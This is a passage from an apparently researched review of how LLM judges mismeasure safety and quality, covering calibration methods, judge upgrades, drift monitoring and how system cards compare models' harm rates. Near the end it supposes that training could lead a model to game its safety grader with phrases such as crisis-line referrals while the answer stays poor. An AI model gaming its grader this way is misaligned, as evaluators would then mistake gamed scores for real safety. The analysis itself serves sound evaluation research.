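| PPI++, model-specific | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
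| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | −0.007 (−0.050 to +0.034) |

For biology, the interval for shared calibration excludes zero, so a reader would confidently conclude that the worse model was better. Model-specific Rogan–Gladen avoids this error, but its interval is too wide to be useful because it divides Gemma 3's score by a J close to zero.

PPI++ was the only method to get the direction right in biology, but it estimated a difference three times the true size, and its interval just misses the true value. Most of the error seems to come from chance in the random split, although Fiedler takes it as evidence that even PPI++ struggles with a very poor judge. The published error rates are consistent with 239 calibration questions, of which Gemma 3 answered 193 correctly and Qwen 163. That is a 12.6-point gap by the answer key, compared with 4.8 points on the rest of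 the questions. PPI++ gave the judge's labels for Gemma 3 almost no weight, as it should with such a low J, so its estimate stayed close to the gap in the unrepresentative sample.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal in biology, with a difference of −0.115 on raw scores and −0.218 after shared calibration. It belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, so bias towards its own family can't explain the result. Both judges accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that they may have wrongly rejected the same ones, but Fiedler doesn't analyse individual answers to find out why.

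The judge did better in mathematics, and its error rates differed less between the two models, with a J of 0.397 on Gemma 3 and 0.516 on Qwen. Shared calibration still put Qwen clearly ahead, although the two models were practically equal. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates lowered Gemma 3's corrected accuracy by about 5.4 points, which is most of the error in that estimate. When two models are this close, even a small bias in the correction can create a false lead.

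The difference between raw scores can also look right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large put both models at about 70% accuracy, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overestimated both by nearly the same amount, so the reported difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true 2.6.

### Checking the error rates first

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. The first is to report J for each graded model, and the second is to report the difference in J between the models, both with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, shared calibration is hard to defend. In biology, both checks indicated a problem. The interval for Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 ran from −0.056 to 0.247, which includes zero, so the judge might have provided no information about that model. The difference in J was −0.289, with an interval from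 −0.456 to −0.125, which excludes zero.

Shared calibration can fail even when the checks pass. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.253 to 0.016, which includes zero, but the shared correction still gave the wrong result. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration.

Another weakness of J is that it adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes can cancel out. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.159 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and its sensitivity was 0.055 higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, although the interval for the difference in specificity clearly didn't. Both changes raised Gemma 3's reported accuracy, because the judge accepted more of its wrong answers and more of its right ones. Shared calibration gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8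 points, when its real lead was 1.2 points.

Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed this problem. It would also have flagged a possible problem in mathematics, where Mistral Large's interval for the difference in sensitivity excluded zero.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether a correction estimated on one system's answers also works on a new system. They label a small sample of the new system's answers and check whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the researcher must recalibrate or not report a level for that system. In their experiment, the correction passed for three systems and failed for a fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful and whose scores were off by 0.31. GPT-5, not people, supplied the reference labels, so the experiment shows that the check can detect a bad correction,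 but not how well the judge matches human opinion.

This check measures the error that matters for the final result, but with a small sample it can detect only large errors. With 200 human labels and a harm rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a correction that is off by three points would often pass.

All these checks require labels from every graded model, and Fiedler acknowledges that this undoes much of the reduction in labeling that shared calibration is meant to provide. Researchers regain that reduction only if the error rates prove stable and they grade the same models again. PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem, since Fiedler proves that adapting it to use another model's labels turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

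When the checks look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim. Choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate would defeat the purpose of the correction.

### A constructed safety example

The MMLU-Pro reversal involved frequent errors and accuracies above 70%. Safety evaluations usually involve rarer events, but the same thing can happen there.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives realistic error rates for a judge when harm is rare. Humans labeled 48 of 1,040 answers from two Llama models as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 and wrongly flagged six others as successful, so its sensitivity was 56% and its false positive rate was 0.6%. Llama Guard 3 missed only three but wrongly flagged 20.

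In this constructed example, Models K and L each give 10,000 answers. Model K's answers are harmful 5% of the time and Model L's 7% of the time. The judge's false positive rate is 0.6% for both models, but its sensitivity is 75% on Model K and 40% on Model L, perhaps because Model L embeds its harmful content in stories.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 500 | 700 |
| Harmful answers caught | 375 | 280 |
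| False alarms | 57 | 56 |
| Reported harm rate | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Corrected with Model K's error rates | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 5.0% | 7.0% |

Model L produces 40% more harm than the model it is compared with, but the judge's scores make it look safer. The reported gap of one point is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.5 points, and collecting more judge labels would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration widens the gap to 1.3 points, still in Model L's favour.

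When the false positive rates are equal, the order reverses if the more harmful model has the lower value of p × J. In this example, that happens when the judge's sensitivity on Model L falls below about 54%. A gap that large is plausible, since the GPT judge in *MultiBreak* had sensitivities from 4% to 92% on five graded models.

With 1,000 random human labels for each model, PPI++ would estimate the true two-point gap with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, compared with about 2.1 points for human labels alone. Either method would nearly always rank the models correctly, though the confidence interval might still include zero.

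### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

A researcher with few human labels might know only roughly how often a judge errs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses this rough knowledge. The method looks for the harm rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make the observed labels most probable, but it considers only error rates within set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% intervals calculated from the human labels, so they narrow as people label more answers.

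The bounds stop a small labelled sample from producing implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues tested the method on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using Llama 3.3 70B to judge answers from an older model, Alpaca-7B. The mean squared error of the estimated harm rate was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group, the mean squared error was more than 30% lower with few labels.

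If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false positive rate distorts the estimate more than an equal mistake about sensitivity. At a harm rate of 2%, the distortion is 49 times as large.

Their experiments don't test reuse, because the human-labelled and judge-labelled answers come from the same graded model. They leave transferring error rates from one task to another for future work.

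Bounds can still help compare models when one of them has no labels. Edwards and colleagues suggest recalculating the Rogan–Gladen estimate over a range of plausible error rates. Suppose a researcher comparing Models K and L knows that the judge's false positive rate is 0.6% on both, but only that its sensitivity on each is between 40% and 75%. Model K's true harm rate could then be anywhere from 5.0% to 9.4%, and Model L's from 3.7% to 7.0%. The ranges overlap, so the researcher can't tell from the judge's scores which model is safer.

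## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced

In the previous section's comparisons, the same judge graded both models. When a developer updates a model, however, months may pass between the safety tests of the old and new versions, and the judge's version, prompt or policy may change in that time. If the judge changes and the old model isn't regraded, the difference between the two scores reflects changes in both the model and the judge.

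### Splitting a measured change into parts

Write F for the false positive rate, and use 0 for the test before the update and 1 for the test after it, so that m₀ and m₁ are the two reported harm rates. Both follow the earlier formula, m = p·Se + (1−p)·F. A useful middle step is the rate that the old error rates would produce at the new base rate, p₁·Se₀ + (1−p₁)·F₀. Going from m₀ to that rate, and from there to m₁, gives

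m₁ − m₀ = J₀(p₁ − p₀) + p₁·ΔSe + (1−p₁)·ΔF

The term J₀(p₁ − p₀) is the real change in harm, shrunk by Youden's J as before. The rest comes from changes in the judge's error rates and would appear even if the model hadn't changed.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after an update, and the judge's false positive rate stays at 2%, but its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Reported harm drops from 9.8% to 7.8%. The whole drop comes from the change in sensitivity, p₁·ΔSe = 0.10 × (−0.20), but it looks as if the update removed about a fifth of the harm. If the false positive rate also rose from 2% to 4%, it would add 1.8 points and offset nearly all of the drop.

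When harm and the error rates change together, the split depends on which J the calculation uses. If true harm in the example fell from 10% to 5%, the reported rate would fall by 4.9 points. The real change accounts for 3.9 of those points with the old J of 0.78, or 2.9 with the new J of 0.58 (and p₀ in place of p₁ in the other terms). Both versions are correct, so anyone who reports such a split should say which J they used.

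The formula doesn't depend on why the error rates changed. A new judge can change them, but so can a new style in the graded model's answers. For example, the HarmBench classifier missed three times as much harm in answers rewritten as stories. Keeping the same judge therefore removes only one of the causes. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports an extreme example from programming, in which the share of one trained model's answers that weren't valid code rose from 0.42% to 66.9% between two runs, while the judge's score fell by less than three points.

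### A better judge can report less harm

Meta has published error rates for its upgrade from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4. The model card, which NVIDIA hosts alongside the classifier, gives Llama Guard 4's sensitivity and false positive rate on Meta's own test set of model outputs, and the change in each from Llama Guard 3. The last column below applies those rates to a model whose answers are harmful 10% of the time.

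| Type of content | Sensitivity, old → new | False positive rate, old → new | Reported harm, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 65% → 69% | 14% → 11% | 19.1% → 16.8% |
| Text in seven other languages | 45% → 43% | 4% → 3% | 8.1% → 7.0% |
| One image | 31% → 41% | 9% → 9% | 11.2% → 12.2% |
| Several images | 41% → 61% | 10% → 9% | 13.1% → 14.2% |

On English text, Llama Guard 4 catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3. It would report less harm in the same answers, because catching more harm adds 0.4 points to the reported rate while raising fewer false alarms removes 2.7. Its figure would be more accurate, but a developer who graded an old model with Llama Guard 3 and a new one with Llama Guard 4 would see a 12% fall in reported harm from the change of judge alone.

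The two effects cancel at a base rate of 43%, and the reported rate would rise at higher base rates. The upgrade would also raise the reported rate for prompts with images, although part of the improvement on prompts with several images is because Meta gave the older vision model only the last image.

The previous upgrade, from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3, also made false positive rates much lower, according to Meta's card on Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. A mostly safe model that never changed would probably have looked safer after each upgrade. Neither card breaks down the error rates by graded model, so we can't tell from them whether an upgrade affects some models more than others.

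### The nearest tests on safety labels

No published study appears to have tested an old safety judge and its successor on human-labelled answers from both an old and a new model. The closest evidence comes from studies that graded the same answers twice but had no human labels.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the judge's prompt. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The table compares two of these prompts, which differ only in wording. Both give the judge an expert persona and ask it to assess an answer claim by claim.

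| Graded model | Harm rate, wording A | Harm rate, wording B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 33.3% | +20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 18.7% | +13.9 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 21.1% | +12.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | +8.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 4.2% | +3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | +2.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than GLM-5 with either wording. If an evaluator had graded GLM-5 with wording A and Sonnet with wording B, Sonnet would have looked more than twice as harmful as GLM-5. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix the comparison, because the change ranges from 2 to 20 points.

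Most of this instability comes from copyright requests. Their reported rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while the rate for every other type of harm varied by 5.4 points or less, including 4.3 points for chemical and biological harm. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they account for about ten of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. Zhang acknowledges that the study can't show which prompt is most accurate.

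A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how easily an effect of prompt wording can be mistaken for a difference between judges. Zhang used three judge models and found that GLM-5 reported more harm (14.2% on average) than Sonnet (7.9%). But GLM-5 judged only with the third wording of each type of prompt. Sonnet's rates with those prompts average about 17%, so the wording explains the difference, and GLM-5 may even be the more lenient judge.

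*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines real changes to a hosted classifier, Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is. In the scores published in 2020 for a widely used dataset, 21,744 of about 99,000 prompts counted as toxic. When the researchers rescored the prompts in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Almost all the prompts whose label changed went from toxic to non-toxic.

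They also rescored the answers of 37 models in HELM, a benchmark that adds models over time and keeps the scores of earlier ones. The benchmark was less than six months old, but the toxicity rates of 13 models had changed, which moved 24 models in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The most recently added models kept their scores. HELM's comparison had thus favoured newer models, because they were graded by a more lenient version of the classifier than older models were.

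Toxic language is only one kind of harm, and Pozzobon and colleagues had no new human labels to show which version was right.

Replacing the judge doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety guardrails, rescored all its stored answers with a different judge and reached the same conclusions, although the absolute attack success rates differed between the judges it tried.

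### Three judge upgrades on research proposals

The most detailed experiment on replacing a judge concerns research proposals, not safety. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used three pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer version from the same family. Both versions scored the same proposals with the same prompt. Zhang and Yang fixed each judge's exact weights so that nothing else could change between runs.

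The 348 proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, with soundness scores from human reviewers. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 as anchors, including 12 with clear flaws and 12 without, and used the rest as a pool of more ordinary cases. The table gives results for the pool. A positive shift means the new judge was stricter. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two judges rank the proposals, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

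| Upgrade | Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | Kendall's tau | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.24) | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | +0.11 (−0.03 to +0.26) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | −0.45 (−0.62 to −0.29) | 0.18 | 59% |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient, so newer judges aren't always stricter. On the anchors, a small set of deliberately clear cases, Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, almost three times the shift in the pool. A set like this can therefore exaggerate a change.

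The average is misleading for Mistral, whose new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without scoring, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, so only the step from assessment to score had failed. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation in scores, and the same version scored 48 pieces of code review without trouble. A test on another task, or with another prompt, could have missed the failure.

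Some turnover in the top 30% happens even when the same judge scores the proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured this baseline and found that the version change added 12 percentage points to it for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. So about two-thirds of Qwen's 37% turnover is noise, while nearly all of Gemma's 39% comes from the version change.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function. It assesses a proposal on several criteria z, such as soundness and novelty, gives them weights w, adds an offset b, and converts the result to a score with a rising curve g:

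score = g(w·z + b)

An upgrade can change each part, and they propose a different remedy for each:

- **Origin.** If only b changes, every proposal moves up or down together and keeps its place in the order. The remedy is to calibrate, by using the anchors to work out how old scores translate into new ones.
- **Order.** If the weights change, some pairs of proposals swap places. No formula based on the old score can undo this, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones. The remedy is to rescore the old items with the new judge, or to keep the old judge.
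- **Resolution.** If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score. Calibration can't restore the lost differences, so the remedy is not to use the new judge for that task.

They classify the change in Qwen as mainly one of origin, the change in Gemma as one of order, and the change in Mistral as a loss of resolution. Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they rated highest.

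Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on the anchors to identify the type of failure before a new judge goes into use. It checks resolution, then order, then origin. They set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, so they tried the audit on two further pairs of hosted models. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration. A larger test supported this, but the shift was 0.73 standard deviations in the pool, compared with 0.45 on the anchors. The two versions put 33% of the pool on different sides of the cutoff, and calibration lowered that to 19%.

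A shift in origin and a change in order are harder to tell apart than the three remedies suggest. In the audit, the order appears to have changed when the tau between the old and new versions is lower than the tau each version reaches with itself when it scores the items twice. All three upgrades in the pool met that condition, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang treat as suitable for calibration. A straight-line conversion from old to new scores corrected most of Qwen's average shift but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved.

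A safety judge that gives only yes-or-no labels can fail in similar ways. A change of origin resembles a moved threshold. The judge flags more or fewer answers of every kind, so sensitivity and the false positive rate rise or fall together, and their effects on the reported harm rate add up. After a change of order, the judge treats different answers as the worst, and these two rates can move in opposite directions, as they did for Llama Guard on English text. A judge that loses resolution labels nearly everything the same way, so J falls towards zero.

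### Version changes in essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) covers more upgrades and compares the models' essay scores with human scores. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on the scale from 0 to 1,000 used in Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table shows how the average score and two measures of agreement with human scores changed between versions. Quadratically weighted kappa is a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

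| Upgrade | Change in average score | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

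All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. Correlation didn't reveal them, because it doesn't measure whether a judge is strict or lenient overall. Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated slightly better with human scores than Sonnet 4.5's did, but were 133 points lower on the same essays. The two Sonnet upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so a developer couldn't have predicted one shift from the other.

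Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that upgrades would change strictness without changing weighted kappa. But kappa clearly moved for four of the five pairs. It barely changed for Llama, and the judges' average scores suggest why. Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human average, and Llama 4 scored them 40 points below it. Both were about equally far from the human average, so a 71-point shift left agreement almost unchanged. A safety judge could likewise go from overcounting harm to undercounting it while its agreement with people stays the same.

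Sunkavalli then tested remedies. If a school scored its essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its students would seem to have declined by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, leaving an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of trials. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect the shift in four of the five upgrades. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between the Opus versions, required about 100 essays.

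Calibration helped much less with individual essays. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and no second marker checked them.

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so a shift could come from the platform's software or from the model. Sunkavalli had prepared 12 test essays to catch unannounced changes in a judge's behaviour. Part-way through the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account, and requests to the model failed.

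Newer versions of a judge aren't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models as judges on four datasets. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between one release and the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. Two judges can be equally accurate and still err on different answers, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that their scores are interchangeable.

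### Did the system or the judge change?

Companies also use judges to monitor products continuously, and a falling score can mean that the product got worse or that the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for telling the two causes apart.

In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every new answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when quality seems to have fallen. Li also runs a second monitor on a fixed set of 200 anchors, old answers with human scores. After every five new answers, the current version of the strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human score. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, a lasting change in the average gap can only come from the judge.

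Checking the gap repeatedly with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one. Li avoids this with a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each anchor that the gap has moved in a particular direction from its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 100 dollars is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Five scoring criteria and two directions require ten such gamblers, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 10%. If the judge has changed, the money tends to grow. If it grew by 5% per anchor, it would pass 100 dollars after 95 anchors, or 475 new answers.

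If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or within a set number of answers after it (the guard window), the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the main alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes after the guard window, it attributes the change to the system. Li proves that when only the system changes, the method wrongly attributes the change to the judge at most 10% of the time. There is no fixed limit on how often it attributes a change in the judge to the system, which happens whenever the main alarm comes before the anchor alarm by more than the guard window. More anchors, more frequent rescoring and a wider window all make this mistake less likely.

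Li tested this on two datasets with human scores, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition:

| Change of judge | Chatbot answers: correctly blamed on the judge | Summaries: correctly blamed on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash (more lenient) | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Same model with a stricter prompt, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

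In 60 of the strict-prompt runs for each dataset, the system also got worse. Li gives the result for summaries as 240 of 240, but the published counts add up to 120.

When the judge was changed to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method never wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system. Li notes that this is partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them. The strict prompt is therefore the harder test. The method also needs enough anchors, rescored often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 answers, it detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 7% of runs, and on the chatbot data it wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system for 48 of 60 simulated strict judges. A standard test repeated after each anchor gave false alarms in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

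The method has two limitations when a model is updated. When both alarms go off close together, it is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so it can't show whether the model changed as well. Also, a new style in the model's answers affects the main monitor but not the anchors, so if that style lowers the judge's scores, the method will attribute the drop to the system even when the answers are as good as before.

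A safety version would also need to track harmful and safe anchors separately. With yes-or-no labels, the average gap on the anchors changes by q·ΔSe + (1−q)·ΔF, where q is the share of anchors that are harmful. For the Llama Guard upgrade on English text, the average gap changes by only +0.5 points when half the anchors are harmful, but the same upgrade lowers the reported rate by 2.9 points on a model whose answers are harmful 2% of the time.

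### What pinning, rescoring and anchors leave uncorrected

An evaluator can pin the judge by keeping its version and prompt the same, rescore the old model's stored answers with the new judge, or measure each judge's error rates on a fixed, human-labelled anchor set.

A hypothetical example shows what each option achieves. Both models give harmful responses 10% of the time, and both judges have a 2% false positive rate on each model. The new judge's sensitivity is 10 percentage points lower than the old one's, and the new model's style lowers either judge's sensitivity by another 10 points.

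| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | sensitivity 0.80, reports 9.8% | sensitivity 0.70, reports 8.8% |
| New model | sensitivity 0.70, reports 8.8% | sensitivity 0.60, reports 7.8% |

Without any remedy, the developer compares 9.8% with 7.8%. Pinning gives 9.8% and 8.8%, and rescoring gives 8.8% and 7.8%. Both remedies remove the effect of the new judge but not that of the new style. Running both judges on both models doesn't expose the remaining error, because both judges show the same false one-point improvement.

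If the anchors are human-labelled answers from the old model, they show that the new judge's sensitivity is 0.70 instead of 0.80. The Rogan–Gladen formula then adjusts the old model's rate to the correct 10%, and the new model's to 5.8/0.68, or 8.5%. The apparent improvement is now 1.5 points, because the correction also magnifies the part of the judge's error that the anchors can't detect.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Practical weakness |
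|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the judge | Changes in the judge | The judge's existing errors, and any change in them caused by the new model's style | Providers can change or withdraw hosted judges |
| Rescoring old answers | The mismatch between two judges | The new judge's errors, including any that differ between the two models | Requires the stored answers |
| Fixed anchor set | Changes in error rates on answers like the anchors | Changes in error rates on new kinds of answers | Anchors become dated, and rare errors need many of them |

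Pinning works best with open-weight judges because an evaluator can store them. Hosted judges may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli. Perspective API will shut down at the end of December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used the API to evaluate language models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score a new model with the classifier those papers used.

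Rescoring needs no human labels, only computing time for the judge, so there is little reason to skip it when the old answers are available. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend it for any comparison with earlier work, and urge researchers to publish their models' answers so that others can rescore them. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set each time and regrading every earlier model if the control scores change. Rescoring can introduce a new bias if the new judge comes from the same family as one of the models, since judges sometimes score related models too highly.

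Detecting a change in false alarms requires more anchors than detecting a change in missed harm. With 100 harmful anchors, a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 means 20 fewer catches, which is easy to notice. With 100 safe anchors, a fall in the false positive rate from 2% to 1% means one fewer false alarm, which could easily be chance, though it would lower the reported rate of a mostly safe model by almost one percentage point. Li also warns that anchor labels can become outdated. If the policy changes what counts as harmful, people have to relabel the anchors before they can treat disagreement between the judge and the labels as the judge's error.

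The evaluator needs human labels for a random sample of the new model's answers to remove the error that all three remedies leave. In the invented case, the evaluator would estimate a sensitivity of 0.60 from those labels, and the corrected rate would be 5.8%/0.58, or 10%.

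## How AI developers compare a new model's safety with an older one's

When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Many cards show the new model's safety scores next to those of earlier models. Judges, which developers often call graders, produce most of these scores.

### Scores from one table and from different cards

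OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, covers two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The main metric, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that the judge rates as not breaking the relevant OpenAI policy, or one minus the reported harm rate. Refusals, cautious partial answers and useless replies all count as passes.

The card compares the new models with an earlier one in the same table. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warned only that values might differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the stronger warning.

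In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.959 in a category called "sexual/minors". In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.810 in a category with the same name. Reported harm therefore rose from 4.1% to 19.0%. A reader who ignores the warning could attribute the whole rise to the model, although the scores don't show how much of it came from the model and how much from changes in the judge, policy or prompts.

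OpenAI discloses many of the changes it makes to its safety tests. In May it merged the "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. In September it replaced the not_unsafe metric with a "safe completion rate", which also covers the model's actions. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log that records corrected health scores and updated alignment tests, and an appendix gives Astra's results on the updated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has a change log.

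OpenAI takes comparison scores from the latest version of each earlier model, so an older model's score in a later system card may come from a different version than the one OpenAI launched.

### Prompts that older models failed

OpenAI built its main safety test, the Production Benchmarks, from difficult ChatGPT conversations, focusing on cases where its existing models didn't yet respond well. The company warns that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary use. In May, for example, the judge classified 30% of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers in the gore category as unsafe.

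At a base rate this high, a judge could undercount harm even if it overcounts it in everyday conversations.

Choosing prompts that older models failed can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each give unsafe answers to 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and 400 of those prompts are the same. If the developer tests both models only on the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model fails all of them and the new one fails 400. Even with a perfect judge, unsafe answers would seem to have fallen by 60%, although the two models give unsafe answers equally often across the 10,000 prompts.

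OpenAI said it expected earlier models to do worse than GPT-6 Astra on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attacker models had written the prompts to break those earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Those prompts help show whether Astra's training works against unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if that attacker was also targeting them.

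### The sensitive-conversations update

The October 2025 addendum compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August 15 and October 3. OpenAI had updated the model to respond better to people in distress, and says the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Language models graded the answers. OpenAI created two new tests, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania. It ran both on the August version as well, so the comparison doesn't depend on scores from an older card.

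A companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives three kinds of evidence:

| Subject | Non-compliant answers by automated test, August → October | Reduction in the automated test | Estimated reduction in real use | Reduction found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% → 8% | about 90% | 65% | 39% |
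| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | about 60% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | about 95% | about 80% | 42% |

The headline range of 65% to 80% matches the estimates from real use. OpenAI attributes the self-harm reduction to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so that figure doesn't measure the model's improvement alone.

The clinicians' results are the only ones in the table that don't depend on an automated judge. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o in every category. But GPT-4o is older than the August version of GPT-5, so this comparison can't confirm the size of the change between August and October.

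OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that GPT-5 had already reduced non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If that reduction and the later 65% applied to the same conversations, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be at least 1 − 0.75 × 0.35, or about 74%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. They may have seen harder conversations or applied a different standard, or the automated judge may have missed more of the new model's faults. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

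Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. At that level, a judge's average agreement with two clinicians couldn't exceed about 86% to 89%. OpenAI doesn't report how often its judge agreed with the clinicians on either model.

A reader would need the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on each version's answers to tell a real reduction from a change in what the judge detects. These rates could differ between versions even if the judge stayed the same. OpenAI uses detailed guides to desired behaviour both to teach the model and to track its performance. Training could therefore lead a model to use phrases that make the judge more likely to rate an answer as good, such as a referral to a crisis line, even when the rest of the answer is poor. There is no direct evidence that this happened here.

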